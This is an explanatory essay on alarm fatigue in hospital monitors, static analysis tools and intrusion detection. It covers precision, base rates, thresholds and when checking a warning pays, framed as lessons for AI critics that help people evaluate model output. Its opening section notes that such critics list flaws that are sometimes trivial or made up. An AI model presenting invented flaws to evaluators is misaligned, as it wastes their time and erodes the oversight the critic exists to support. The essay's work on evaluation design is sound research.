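# Alarm fatigue in static analysis and hospital monitoring, and what it suggests for AI critics

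## False alarms, precision and the decision to ignore a warning

Alarm fatigue is a slower or less frequent response to alarms, which people attribute to exposure to many false or useless ones. The term is used mostly in hospitals. Experimental psychologists study the closely related cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning after experiencing false ones. Programmers have no settled name for the behaviour, though they know it well from tools that print hundreds of doubtful warnings. In all these cases, a detector finds real problems, but the people it should help have stopped acting on its warnings.

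A static analysis tool reads a program's source code and looks for mistakes without running the program. It can find a calculation whose result will not fit in the memory set aside for it, or a test that never runs. Each finding appears as a warning attached to a line of code, and a developer decides whether to change the line. Google, which runs such tools on nearly all of its code, shows most warnings while a colleague reviews the change, because the developer is already prepared to make edits then. Most individual warnings concern small matters, and the developer can usually decide what to do by reading the code.

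A bedside monitor continuously measures vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading goes above or below a set limit. A failing heart can set off the alarm, but so can a loose electrode or a patient rolling over. The nurse who hears it may be with a patient in another room and has to walk over to find the cause. If most alarms are false, most of these trips are unnecessary, but a patient can die if nobody answers a real one.

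An AI critic is a model that writes critiques of another model's output. Developers of AI systems ask people to evaluate answers and use their judgements in further training, but a person can easily overlook an error in a long program or a technical argument. The critic gives the evaluator a list of alleged flaws, some real, some trivial and some made up. The evaluator must spend time on each point to learn which it is, so they are in much the same position as a programmer checking static analysis warnings or a nurse checking monitor alarms.

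### Precision, recall and the base rate

A detector of this kind either flags a case or does not, and the case either has the problem or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A flagged problem is a hit, or true positive. A flag on a case without the problem is a false alarm, or false positive. A problem the detector does not flag is a miss, and a case without the problem that it leaves unflagged is a correct rejection.

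Recall is the share of real problems that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags wrongly. Both describe the detector from the builder's side, because computing them requires knowing the truth about every case. The person who receives the warnings experiences precision, the share of warnings that are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) makes this point about operators of industrial alarm systems, whose experience can give them a fair picture of how often an alarm is right but not of the system's underlying technical properties.

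Precision follows from recall, the false-alarm rate and one further number, the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases examined. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, N × b have the problem, and the detector flags N × b × r of them. The other N × (1 − b) cases are sound, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the true warnings by all warnings, N cancels:

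precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A monitor with high recall and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when dangerous events are rare. For example, if a monitor checks a patient's condition in short intervals and 1% of them contain a dangerous event, there are 100 events in 10,000 intervals. A monitor with 99% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 99 of those events, along with 495 of the 9,900 uneventful intervals. The nurse therefore hears 594 alarms, five in six of them false, so precision is about 17%.

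Better recall would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every event would still reach only 16.8% precision. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 50%, and reaching 90% would take a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%, or one wrong flag in 900 uneventful intervals. The base rate matters as much as the monitor. The table keeps the same monitor and changes only how common the event is.

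| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 intervals | False alarms per 10,000 intervals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 250 | 95% |

The same arithmetic surprises people in medical screening. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease.

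Human-factors researchers applied the argument to alarms in the 1990s. Getty, Swets and colleagues observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Radar and detection software could by then combine a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate, but collisions are so rare in ordinary driving that only a small proportion of alarms would signal a real one.

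The same detector can therefore do well in a trial and badly in use, if the people who ran the trial filled half of it with faulty cases. In a laboratory study, Manzey and colleagues simulated an alarm system with 80% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate, and moved its precision from 10% to 90% only by changing how often faults occurred. (By the formula, that takes a base rate of about 5% at one end and 82% at the other.) Precision can also fall when a team fixes the bugs that a checker finds and learns not to write new ones. The base rate drops, so a growing share of what the unchanged checker still reports is false.

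Statisticians use "false-positive rate" for the share of sound cases that a detector flags, which is the false-alarm rate as defined here. Software engineers commonly use the same phrase for the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus precision. In the worked example the first figure is 5% and the second is 83%, so a tolerance limit stated in one sense is meaningless if read in the other. Field studies mostly report the share of warnings that are false, because calculating the false-alarm rate requires a count of sound cases, and nobody can say how many places in a program could have contained a bug but did not.

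### Moving the threshold

A detector computes a continuous value, such as an oxygen reading or a confidence score, and flags a case when the value crosses a threshold. Healthy patients sometimes produce low readings and sick patients sometimes produce normal ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Moving the threshold to catch more sick patients also flags more healthy ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, therefore distinguishes a detector's sensitivity (how well its evidence separates problems from sound cases) from its threshold (how much evidence it takes to trigger a warning). Better sensors or better analysis can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

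Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, traded misses for false alarms by lowering the threshold of a simulated cockpit alarm that warned student pilots of aircraft on a conflicting path. Each condition had 80 aircraft, of which 46 were real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the alarm missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower one, it missed 4 and gave 16. It classified 60 of the 80 aircraft correctly at either threshold. Lowering the threshold raised recall from 78% to 91% and the false-alarm rate from 29% to 47%, but reduced precision only from 78% to 72%.

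The lower threshold caught six more conflicts and produced six more false alarms, but more than half of the aircraft in the simulation were on a conflicting path, a far higher share than in real airspace. If only 1% were, switching to the lower threshold would catch about 13 more conflicts among 10,000 aircraft and produce about 1,750 more false alarms, or some 134 for each additional catch. Overall precision would drop only from 2.6% to 1.9%, even though fewer than 1% of the added alarms would be true. Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold therefore needs to know the precision of the added alarms, and overall precision is a bad guide to it.

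Wickens and Colcombe note that designers nevertheless tend to set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. That is often true in a single case, but the assumption fails when false alarms change how people treat the next alarm. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of a useful system "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. They trace the problem to designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

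The threshold affects both compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. A nurse complies by walking to the bed at every alarm, and relies on the monitor by not looking at the patient's readings between alarms. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and developed it in a later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. On this account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, so a lower threshold should make people slower to answer the alarm but more at ease when it is silent. Researchers dispute whether the two are independent, since some experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

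The effect on the user's other work is harder to predict. Fewer misses allow a pilot to stop watching the traffic display and concentrate on flying, but more alarms mean more interruptions if the pilot eventually checks them. Wickens and Colcombe point out that these effects oppose each other, which they think may explain why earlier experiments on the question gave such mixed results.

### What counts as a false positive

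So far we have treated each warning as either true or false. People who complain about false positives often mean something broader, and the term covers at least three different complaints.

A warning can be factually wrong, as when the code is correct, or when an electrode has come loose and the heart is beating normally. It can also be accurate but not worth acting on, as when a patient's oxygen reading dips just below the limit and recovers before anyone could reach the bed. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee's study of imperfect collision warnings in cars, uses separate terms for the two cases. A "false alarm" is a random activation that corresponds to no threat and that the driver cannot interpret. An "unnecessary alarm" occurs in a situation that the algorithm classes as hazardous and the driver does not. In hospitals, an alarm that calls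 for a clinical response is "actionable", and an alarm can be physiologically accurate without being actionable. For an AI critic, the counterpart of the unnecessary alarm is the nitpick, a point that is correct but too minor to help the evaluator.

Other warnings are correct and important, but the reader does not understand them. Google describes a check on a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. Developers who used other placeholders received a warning that they had passed too many arguments. They counted the arguments, found that they matched the placeholders in number, and reported the check as broken. Such reports came in every week until the team explained in the warning message that the function accepts only %s.

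Google uses the term "effective false positive" for all of this, meaning any report on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the report is correct. A mistaken warning does not count if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because the code reads better afterwards. The measure is useful because a company can observe developers' actions on a large scale without having an expert judge each warning. Its weakness is that developers ignore warnings for many reasons, so a serious and correct warning counts as an effective false positive if the developer ignores it because a deadline is an hour away.

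A tool's measured precision can vary greatly with the definition used. Suppose that of 100 warnings, 20 are wrong, 30 are correct but trivial, and 10 are correct and important but incomprehensible. Precision is 80% if all correct warnings count, 50% if they must also be important, and 40% if they must be comprehensible as well. The remedies also differ. Wrong warnings need a better detector, trivial ones need a different choice of what to report, and incomprehensible ones need clearer wording.

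### When checking a warning pays

Ignoring a warning can be a sensible decision, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose that checking a warning costs c and settles whether the problem is real. Suppose also that catching a real problem has the value V, by which is meant the harm avoided less the cost of the repair. Someone who checks many warnings of precision p pays c each time and gains V in a share p of cases. Someone who ignores them pays and gains nothing. Checking therefore pays if

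p × V > c, or equivalently p > c / V

The ratio c / V is the break-even precision. Suppose a check takes a developer ten minutes. If the warning concerns a confusing name that would waste twelve minutes of a later reader's time, the break-even precision is 83%, so checking warnings from a tool that is wrong one time in four takes more time than it saves. For a bug that would take five hours to trace after release, the break-even precision is 3.3%. For a security hole that would take 500 hours to clean up, it is one in 3,000. The monitor with 17% precision requires about six checks per real event, so checking its alarms is worthwhile if catching an event is worth more than six checks.

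The tolerable percentage of false warnings therefore varies between settings, and even between warnings from one tool. A person who follows this rule and gives up on a tool as soon as 20% of its warnings are false must think a real catch is worth only 1.25 times the effort of a check. For most bugs that seems too low. Such a limit more likely reflects things the rule leaves out, such as irritation or the availability of a better tool.

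V also depends on what else would catch the problem, so a warning can lose its value when other safeguards improve. If later testing would find four in five of those five-hour bugs anyway, with no extra time lost, the warning helps only with the remaining one in five. V then falls from 300 minutes to 60, and the break-even precision rises from 3.3% to 17%.

People can often act on a warning without checking it, but acting on a false warning can do harm, W. A patient might get an unneeded drug, and Google observes that a code change made to satisfy a warning can introduce a bug into working software. At precision p, checking avoids W in the share 1 − p of cases where the warning is false, so it is better than acting directly if (1 − p) × W > c, where c is the effort of checking. If acting on a true warning is worth V = 100, with W = 20 and c = 5 in the same unit, the best policy is to ignore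 warnings below 5% precision, check them between 5% and 75%, where they leave the most doubt, and act at once above 75%.

When someone can't check an alarm, as with a remote smoke detector, they can only act on it or ignore it. Acting is the better choice if p × V > (1 − p) × W, so when V and W are equal, p must exceed 50%. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones does best to answer either all of them or none, since answering a random portion has no advantage. Manzey and colleagues therefore say that always ignoring an alarm may be rational when most of its alerts are false and a miss is not much worse than a false alarm.

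This is hard to call rational because c and V often fall on different people. Users suffer from the bug that a developer would have spent the ten minutes checking for, and patients bear the risk when a nurse doesn't walk over to check an alarm. Ignoring a warning can therefore be reasonable given the worker's incentives but bad for the hospital or the company. Manzey and colleagues conclude that where misses are far more consequential than false alarms, an organisation should give operators binding orders to respond to every alarm rather than leave the decision to them. Airlines usually do so for the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision.

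The rule also treats each warning as if it were the only claim on a person's time. Suppose a developer has one free hour and 26 warnings, each of which takes ten minutes to check, and that a real problem loses the developer 100 minutes if it is missed. Six of the warnings come from a checker with 50% precision, so checking each one has an expected saving of 50 minutes. The other twenty come from a checker with 20% precision and have an expected saving of 20 minutes each. All 26 are worth checking, but that would take more than four hours, so the developer sensibly checks the first six and skips the other twenty, which on average contain four real problems. An onlooker who saw the developer ignore every warning from the second checker could not tell whether the reason was lack of time or distrust.

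### Habituation, discounting and overload

Researchers and practitioners offer several explanations of why people stop answering alarms, and the explanations differ in what they recommend.

One explanation for ignored alarms is habituation. An animal or a person reacts less and less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, as people who live beside a railway stop hearing the trains. This does not require any judgement about accuracy. If habituation is what happens on a hospital ward, the nurse who fails to respond has in some sense not noticed the alarm, and a new sound should restore the response for a while, even if the alarm is no more accurate than before.

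On the account of reasoned discounting, people notice the alarm and respond according to how often they have learned it is right, roughly as the checking rule prescribes. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), the first book-length psychology of false alarms, is closer to this view because it deals with the credibility of warning systems and includes attempts to restore it by explaining what had caused a false alarm. Such an explanation could well help someone who had concluded that the alarm was unreliable, but it could hardly help someone who had merely stopped hearing it.

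Under overload, people leave some alarms unanswered because they don't have time for all of them, like the developer with one free hour. This can happen even when they are still alert to the alarms and trust them. If overload is the cause, the same person's response rate to the same alarm should fall in the busy hours of a shift and recover in the quiet ones.

The explanations come apart most clearly when one imagines changing the number of alarms and their precision separately.

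| Explanation | Fewer alarms, same precision | Same number of alarms, higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response recovers gradually | Little change, unless true alarms keep the signal meaningful |
| Reasoned discounting | No change in response to each alarm | Response rises once people have learned of the improvement |
| Overload | Response rises at once | No improvement, and possibly a decline |

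The last cell lists a possible decline because a true alarm usually takes longer to deal with than a false one. A nurse can silence an alarm from a loose electrode in seconds, whereas a real emergency can take an hour. The prediction for habituation is hedged because habituation depends on repetition without consequence, so a higher share of true alarms could slow it. The prediction would then be closer to that of discounting.

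Early experiments lend some support to the idea that people calculate whether to respond to a warning. Getty and colleagues paid participants bonuses for quick responses to warnings and for accurate work on another task, and found response strategies that were "essentially optimal" for those payments. The students in Meyer's experiment adjusted only partly to the validity of the warnings, and they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. They therefore responded more than the checking rule recommends, whereas habituation would have made them respond less. But a laboratory session can reveal little about the effects of years on a ward, so these results are stronger evidence for discounting than against habituation.

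The two changes in the table seldom happen separately. If a ward with 100 alarms a day, 10 of them real, removes 50 of the false ones, the number of alarms halves and precision rises from 10% to 20%. All three explanations predict that nurses will then respond better, so an improvement would not show what caused it. Finding the cause requires varying precision while holding the number of alarms and the workload fixed, which is hard to do with patients but fairly easy in a laboratory.

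## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

Most laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms follow roughly the same design. Participants work on a demanding main task while an alarm of known precision interrupts them. The experimenter measures how often they respond to the alarm and how well they do at both the main task and handling the alarms.

### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a main task that took concentration and physical coordination, along with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each alarm also had one of three levels of urgency, indicated by the colour of a light (green, yellow or red) and an aircraft cockpit sound.

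About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, someone who expected 75% of alarms to be true would answer about three in four. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none of them. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the doctoral dissertation on these students, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest but statistically significant effects on how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded.

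Matching works badly when true and false alarms look alike, though it feels like a reasonable compromise. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone matches that rate by answering 25 at random. About 6 of the answered alarms will be true and 19 false, and 19 true alarms will go unanswered. Of the 100 decisions, 62 or 63 will be correct. Ignoring every alarm would give 75 correct decisions, and answering every alarm would catch all 25 real problems.

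A group average can also look like matching when many individuals are responding differently. In the first of the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while containers passed a quality check at about six a minute. When the alarm system flagged a container as possibly bad, a red light came on, and the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it through, without being able to inspect it. The alarm's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Everyone first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true error counts, so they knew how reliable it was.

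By the second half of the session, the average response rate had settled at about 16% of alarms in the group with 10% precision and nearly 100% in the two groups with the highest precision. Among the groups with lower precision, the average rose with precision much as matching predicts. But of the 35 participants whose alarm was right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered practically all of them. Those who answered some and ignored others mostly answered more than matching would predict (66% at 50% precision, for example). Manzey and colleagues suspect that these participants compromised because they were reluctant to ignore an alarm altogether.

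The share of people who match is therefore not always the 90% found in the 1995 experiment. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss later reviewed his own studies and found that at most 12% of participants gave all-or-none responses when they could check an alarm, and up to 52% did when they could not.

The precision at which people start to neglect an alarm varies as well. Participants in the experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slowed down markedly only at 25%. In the chemical plant, some people ignored nearly all alarms even when 50% were true.

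### Letting people check an alarm

The results changed almost completely when Manzey and colleagues allowed people to check the alarms. In their second experiment, 80 students could click a button to see a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do any arithmetic. This is closer to the situation of a programmer who can read the flagged code, or an evaluator who can check an AI critic's claims.

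Nobody with a low-precision alarm now ignored 90% of the alarms. Of the 32 participants whose alarm was right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half in the second block of trials. Participants usually checked, even though most checks showed that the alarm was false. They therefore made the most accurate decisions when precision was lowest, handling 98% of alarms correctly at 10% precision, compared with 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%, where they often acted without checking.

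This diligence left less time for the arithmetic. Participants whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less completed about 61 supply orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The experiment's payments allow a rough estimate of whether checking was worthwhile. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a check that corrected a mistake gained four points. An order earned 1.5 points and took about ten seconds at the pace of the first experiment, so an eight-second check used time that could have earned a little over one point. By the checking rule, the break-even precision was just under 30%. People kept checking even at 10% precision, when a check gained 0.4 points on average and they could have earned nearly three times as much from arithmetic in the same time.

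Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking" and note that it was asymmetric. When the alarm was right 90% of the time, participants usually sent the container straight to rework, accepting a 10% risk of needless work. When the alarm was wrong 90% of the time, almost nobody accepted the same 10% risk of letting a bad container through, although the penalty was identical. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse than their penalty in points. People may also find it easier to excuse an error made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

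In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, again with 60 students, Manzey and colleagues went back to the shorter check and added another task, in which participants opened and closed valves in a fixed order. Neglect of the alarm returned, but only in the group with 10% precision, where 3 of 12 ignored more than 90% of alarms. At 30% precision participants still mostly checked, and at 70% they mostly acted without checking.

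The fourth experiment helps distinguish between the competing explanations of alarm fatigue because it changed the workload but not the alarm. Overload evidently contributes to neglect, but the busy participants were selective. They stopped attending to the alarm least likely to be true, as reasoned discounting would predict, and saved time on the more trustworthy ones by skipping the check. If lack of time were the whole explanation, they would have dropped alarms indiscriminately.

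Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of experiments on imperfect aids. Blind compliance, or acting without checking, increased with the aid's precision, and people checked more often when the aid performed worse. Schuler then ran an experiment in which 125 participants steered a cursor and looked for threats in images with an aid's help. They learned after each trial whether they had been right, and over the session their behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be optimal. They gave up some accuracy in finding threats to free attention for steering.

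*Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, reports a related experiment with 41 participants, in which compliance, reliance and scores all rose as people gained experience with the aid. Participants in the second chemical-plant experiment also ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. If exposure to false alarms by itself wore people down, both trends should have gone the other way. These results look much more like learning than fatigue, though the sessions may have been too short for fatigue to develop.

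### The 70% reliability figure

People usually quote 70% as the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues examined the figure closely in *Separation Management* (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which needed a standard for a tool that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths.

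Wickens and Dixon counted 16 studies and 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of +2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

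Reliability in this calculation is the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those in which it rightly stays silent:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

Reliability here means overall accuracy, which can be very different from precision. The bedside monitor in the earlier example is 95% reliable by this definition, although five in six of its alarms are false. A broken monitor that never sounded would be 99% reliable. Manzey and colleagues raised their alarm's precision from 10% to 90%, but its reliability rose only from about 61% to 76%. The synthesis therefore doesn't show that people tolerate up to 30% false warnings.

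Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, instead of significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table lists six of the aids in their data. A positive d means that people did better with the aid.

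| Task that the aid supported | Another task at the same time? | Reliability | Precision | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | No | 75% | 23% | +1.0 and +1.8 |
| Artificial detection task | No | 95% | 40% | +0.4 and +0.5 |
| Baggage screening | No | 78% | 47% | +0.6 to +2.5 |
| Driving a car | No | 71% | 56% | +1.1 |
| Reading a gauge (false-alarm-prone aid) | Yes | 60% | 56% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
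| Operating a drone (miss-prone aid) | Yes | 64% | 94% | −0.4 and −0.7 |

Across the comparisons for which precision was known, Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision (the share of its warnings that were true) and its benefit. One aid helped people search a display even though more than three-quarters of its warnings were false. Another, whose warnings were true 94% of the time, was associated with worse drone operation because it missed a third of the problems. Reliability did predict benefit, which was estimated to fall to zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, too wide for the estimate to serve as a standard.

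The crossover also rests on very little evidence. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from Wickens and Dixon's research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without these two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. In both, participants used the aid while doing another task, whereas most of the aids that helped were tested on people with no other task. The apparent crossover may therefore partly reflect workload.

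Rein and colleagues found a further difficulty when they applied the standard to the conflict-warning tool. The tool passed if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and failed if they counted none. Most pairs of aircraft are never near each other, so an analyst can raise the calculated reliability of such a tool by counting more of these pairs.

Even an accurate aid may not help much. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received judgements from an aid that would be right about 93% of the time at a neutral threshold. The aid also estimated how certain each judgement was. Participants still used the advice very inefficiently, while pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better. The aid's reliability limits what a person and the aid can achieve together, but people often fall well short of that limit because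 they give good advice too little weight.

### False alarms compared with misses

The worst result in the table comes from an experiment that tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, and participants had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%), one erring toward false alarms and the other toward misses.

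One aid caught all 40 failures and gave 32 false alarms, so its precision was 56%. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 0.8 seconds with no aid. They were also worse than both other groups at telling failures from normal readings. When the aid gave a false alarm, they agreed with it about a third of the time.

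The false alarms also seem to have affected what people did while the alarm was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so participants could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But during the silence they controlled the target less well than people with the perfect aid. They were presumably still watching the gauge, which means that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses reduced only reliance. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as quickly as people with the perfect aid did.

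Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Frequent alarms are distracting in themselves. People notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until much later, so false alarms may do more harm to their general trust in the aid. Participants may also have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm.

They conclude that false alarms are worse than misses, but their two groups differed in the number of interruptions as well as in the precision of the alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid in 8. The false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were also almost uninformative, because a failure occurred in half of all trials and an alarm raised the probability only to 56%. The harm done by such a poor alarm system is weak evidence about the effect of a moderate change in threshold.

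Wickens and Colcombe made a more moderate change to a simulated cockpit alarm and got a different result. They lowered its threshold, which reduced precision only slightly. Student pilots complied less with the alarm, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. Slower responses may have helped, because the paths of two aircraft become easier to judge as they approach each other. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms, since misses are harmful too.

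The chemical-plant experiments also show how sensitive people can be to misses. When participants could check containers that the system had passed, they checked practically none if 98% of its silences were correct, but about 40% if 93% were correct. With the extra task to do, they checked only about 9%. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, though they had not designed the experiments to test this. On this evidence, neither type of error is worse in general. False alarms seem most harmful when they are so frequent that the alarm carries almost no information, and misses lead to a lot of extra checking whenever people have time for it.

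### Triage of intrusion alerts

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. Analysts discard the harmless alerts and escalate the rest for investigation. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, notes that it is not uncommon for 99% of alerts to be false. His university's system raised about 100 alarms a day and marked about 10,000 other events as notable, but only two to four incidents a day were real.

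Roden built a simulated system called Cry Wolf and asked 51 participants to classify its alerts. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 96% were. (He calls this share the false-alarm rate, but it is one minus precision.) Participants had a reference guide to help them recognise suspicious activity, which listed how much concern various locations deserved and the usual travel times between them.

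The group with 96% false alerts caught nearly all the attacks, while the group with 50% caught about 90%. Both groups were about equally good at dismissing harmless alerts, but the group with fewer false alerts worked 39% faster and its escalations had about 60% higher precision. Roden sees a trade-off in which an oversensitive system may make analysts better at catching attacks, but they also escalate more harmless alerts by mistake. He suggests that people learn what normal activity looks like from a long run of false alarms, which makes an attack stand out.

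The difference in precision is weaker evidence of poor human judgement than it seems, because precision also depends on the share of alerts that are real. If an analyst always escalates 90% of attacks and 20% of harmless alerts, 82% of the escalations are correct when half of the alerts are real, but only 16% are correct when 4% are real. The recall figures should also be read with caution. When 4% of alerts are real, a list of 100 contains only four attacks, so a single miss lowers a participant's recall by 25 percentage points.

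The slowdown is more informative, because it shows that false alerts take up time even when the analysts' accuracy holds up. Roden cites earlier research that puts human tolerance for false alarms at about 50%, yet his participants remained attentive at 96%. But their only task was to classify alerts. Like the people in the chemical plant who could check an alarm and were not too busy, they had a way to judge each alert and time to use it. An analyst with hundreds of alerts in the queue and other duties has much less time for each one.

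### Limits of the designs

Most of these participants were students, and they had used the alarm for hours at most. Each block in the chemical plant task lasted about 13 minutes, and the 80 trials with the gauge took 40 minutes. These sessions were long enough for participants to learn how often an alarm is right, but probably too short to show any habituation that develops over years.

The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Manzey and colleagues point out that their participants responded to an alarm with a couple of clicks, whereas a real response usually takes a good deal of work, so the results may overestimate how often people comply with a fairly trustworthy alarm. They also penalized misses and false alarms equally. In most workplaces a miss is much worse, so people there might be less willing to ignore an alarm that is right half the time than some of these students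 were.

The experimenters also set the alarm rates and made problems far more common than they usually are. Half of the trials with the gauge contained a failure. Participants could not raise the threshold, complain to the manufacturer or switch the alarm off, the responses that matter most when a worker is free to abandon a tool. In several experiments they learned whether their decisions had been right, or saw the alarm's exact error counts. Outside the laboratory, a person who ignores an alarm may never find out whether it was real.

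People's beliefs about how often an alarm is false can differ from its actual record. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States about tornado warnings and found no correlation between the share of warnings that people thought were false and the actual share in their county. The actual share also did not predict whether people took protective action such as sheltering. Those who believed that more warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to act. Tornado warnings are rare and concern a danger to the listener's own life, so the finding may not carry over to alarms that sound all day about a patient or a program. Still, it is a reason not to use a laboratory curve to predict the response rate in a real workplace.

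## Records from static analysis tools at Google, Coverity and Facebook

Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, developers at a software company are largely free to ignore a tool for years, complain about it or get it switched off. Google, Facebook and Coverity, a company that sells static analysis software, have published accounts of how their own developers or customers reacted to warnings. Most of the writers helped build or deploy the tools they describe, and nobody ran a controlled experiment, but the developers were doing their ordinary work.

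### FindBugs at Google

FindBugs is a free tool that searches Java programs for nearly 300 patterns that suggest a mistake. The most common pattern at Google was code that used a value before checking whether it existed. FindBugs's makers estimate that less than 50% of its warnings are false, a bound too loose to be much use to a developer.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of developers' routine. In 2006 a small team began running it every night over all of Google's code and listed the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few developers looked at the list, because checking it took them away from their normal work and the mixture of old and new warnings was distracting. Low precision was probably not the main obstacle, since most developers never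 looked at the list and so didn't see its false alarms.

Most of the warnings were correct. In *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues (2007) sorted 1,127 high- and medium-priority warnings from several Google projects. They judged 193 (17%) to be impossible, meaning the error could never occur when the program ran, and 127 (11%) to be trivial. Developers had fixed 518 (46%), and the other 289 (26%) were still open. Precision was 83% if every possible error counts, 72% if trivial errors are excluded, and 46% if only fixed errors count.

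Ayewah and colleagues examined 379 FindBugs warnings in Sun Microsystems' version of Java 6 and found an even wider gap between correct warnings and important ones. FindBugs had misanalysed the code in 5 cases, but another 160 warnings concerned errors that could not happen in practice or would have little or no effect. Only 38 pointed to code that would clearly behave very differently from what its author intended.

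At Google, the age of a bug also affected whether anyone fixed it. After developers had used the tool for six months, the bugs they had fixed were 5 months old on average, and the open ones were 9 months old. Ayewah and colleagues explain that old code may be due for replacement, that its author may have moved to another project, and that people trust code that has long run without trouble.

For the second attempt, the team sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009 Google also held a company-wide "Fixit" week, when hundreds of engineers worked through FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, and 1,746 of these led to bug reports, but the engineers fixed only 640 (16% of those reviewed).

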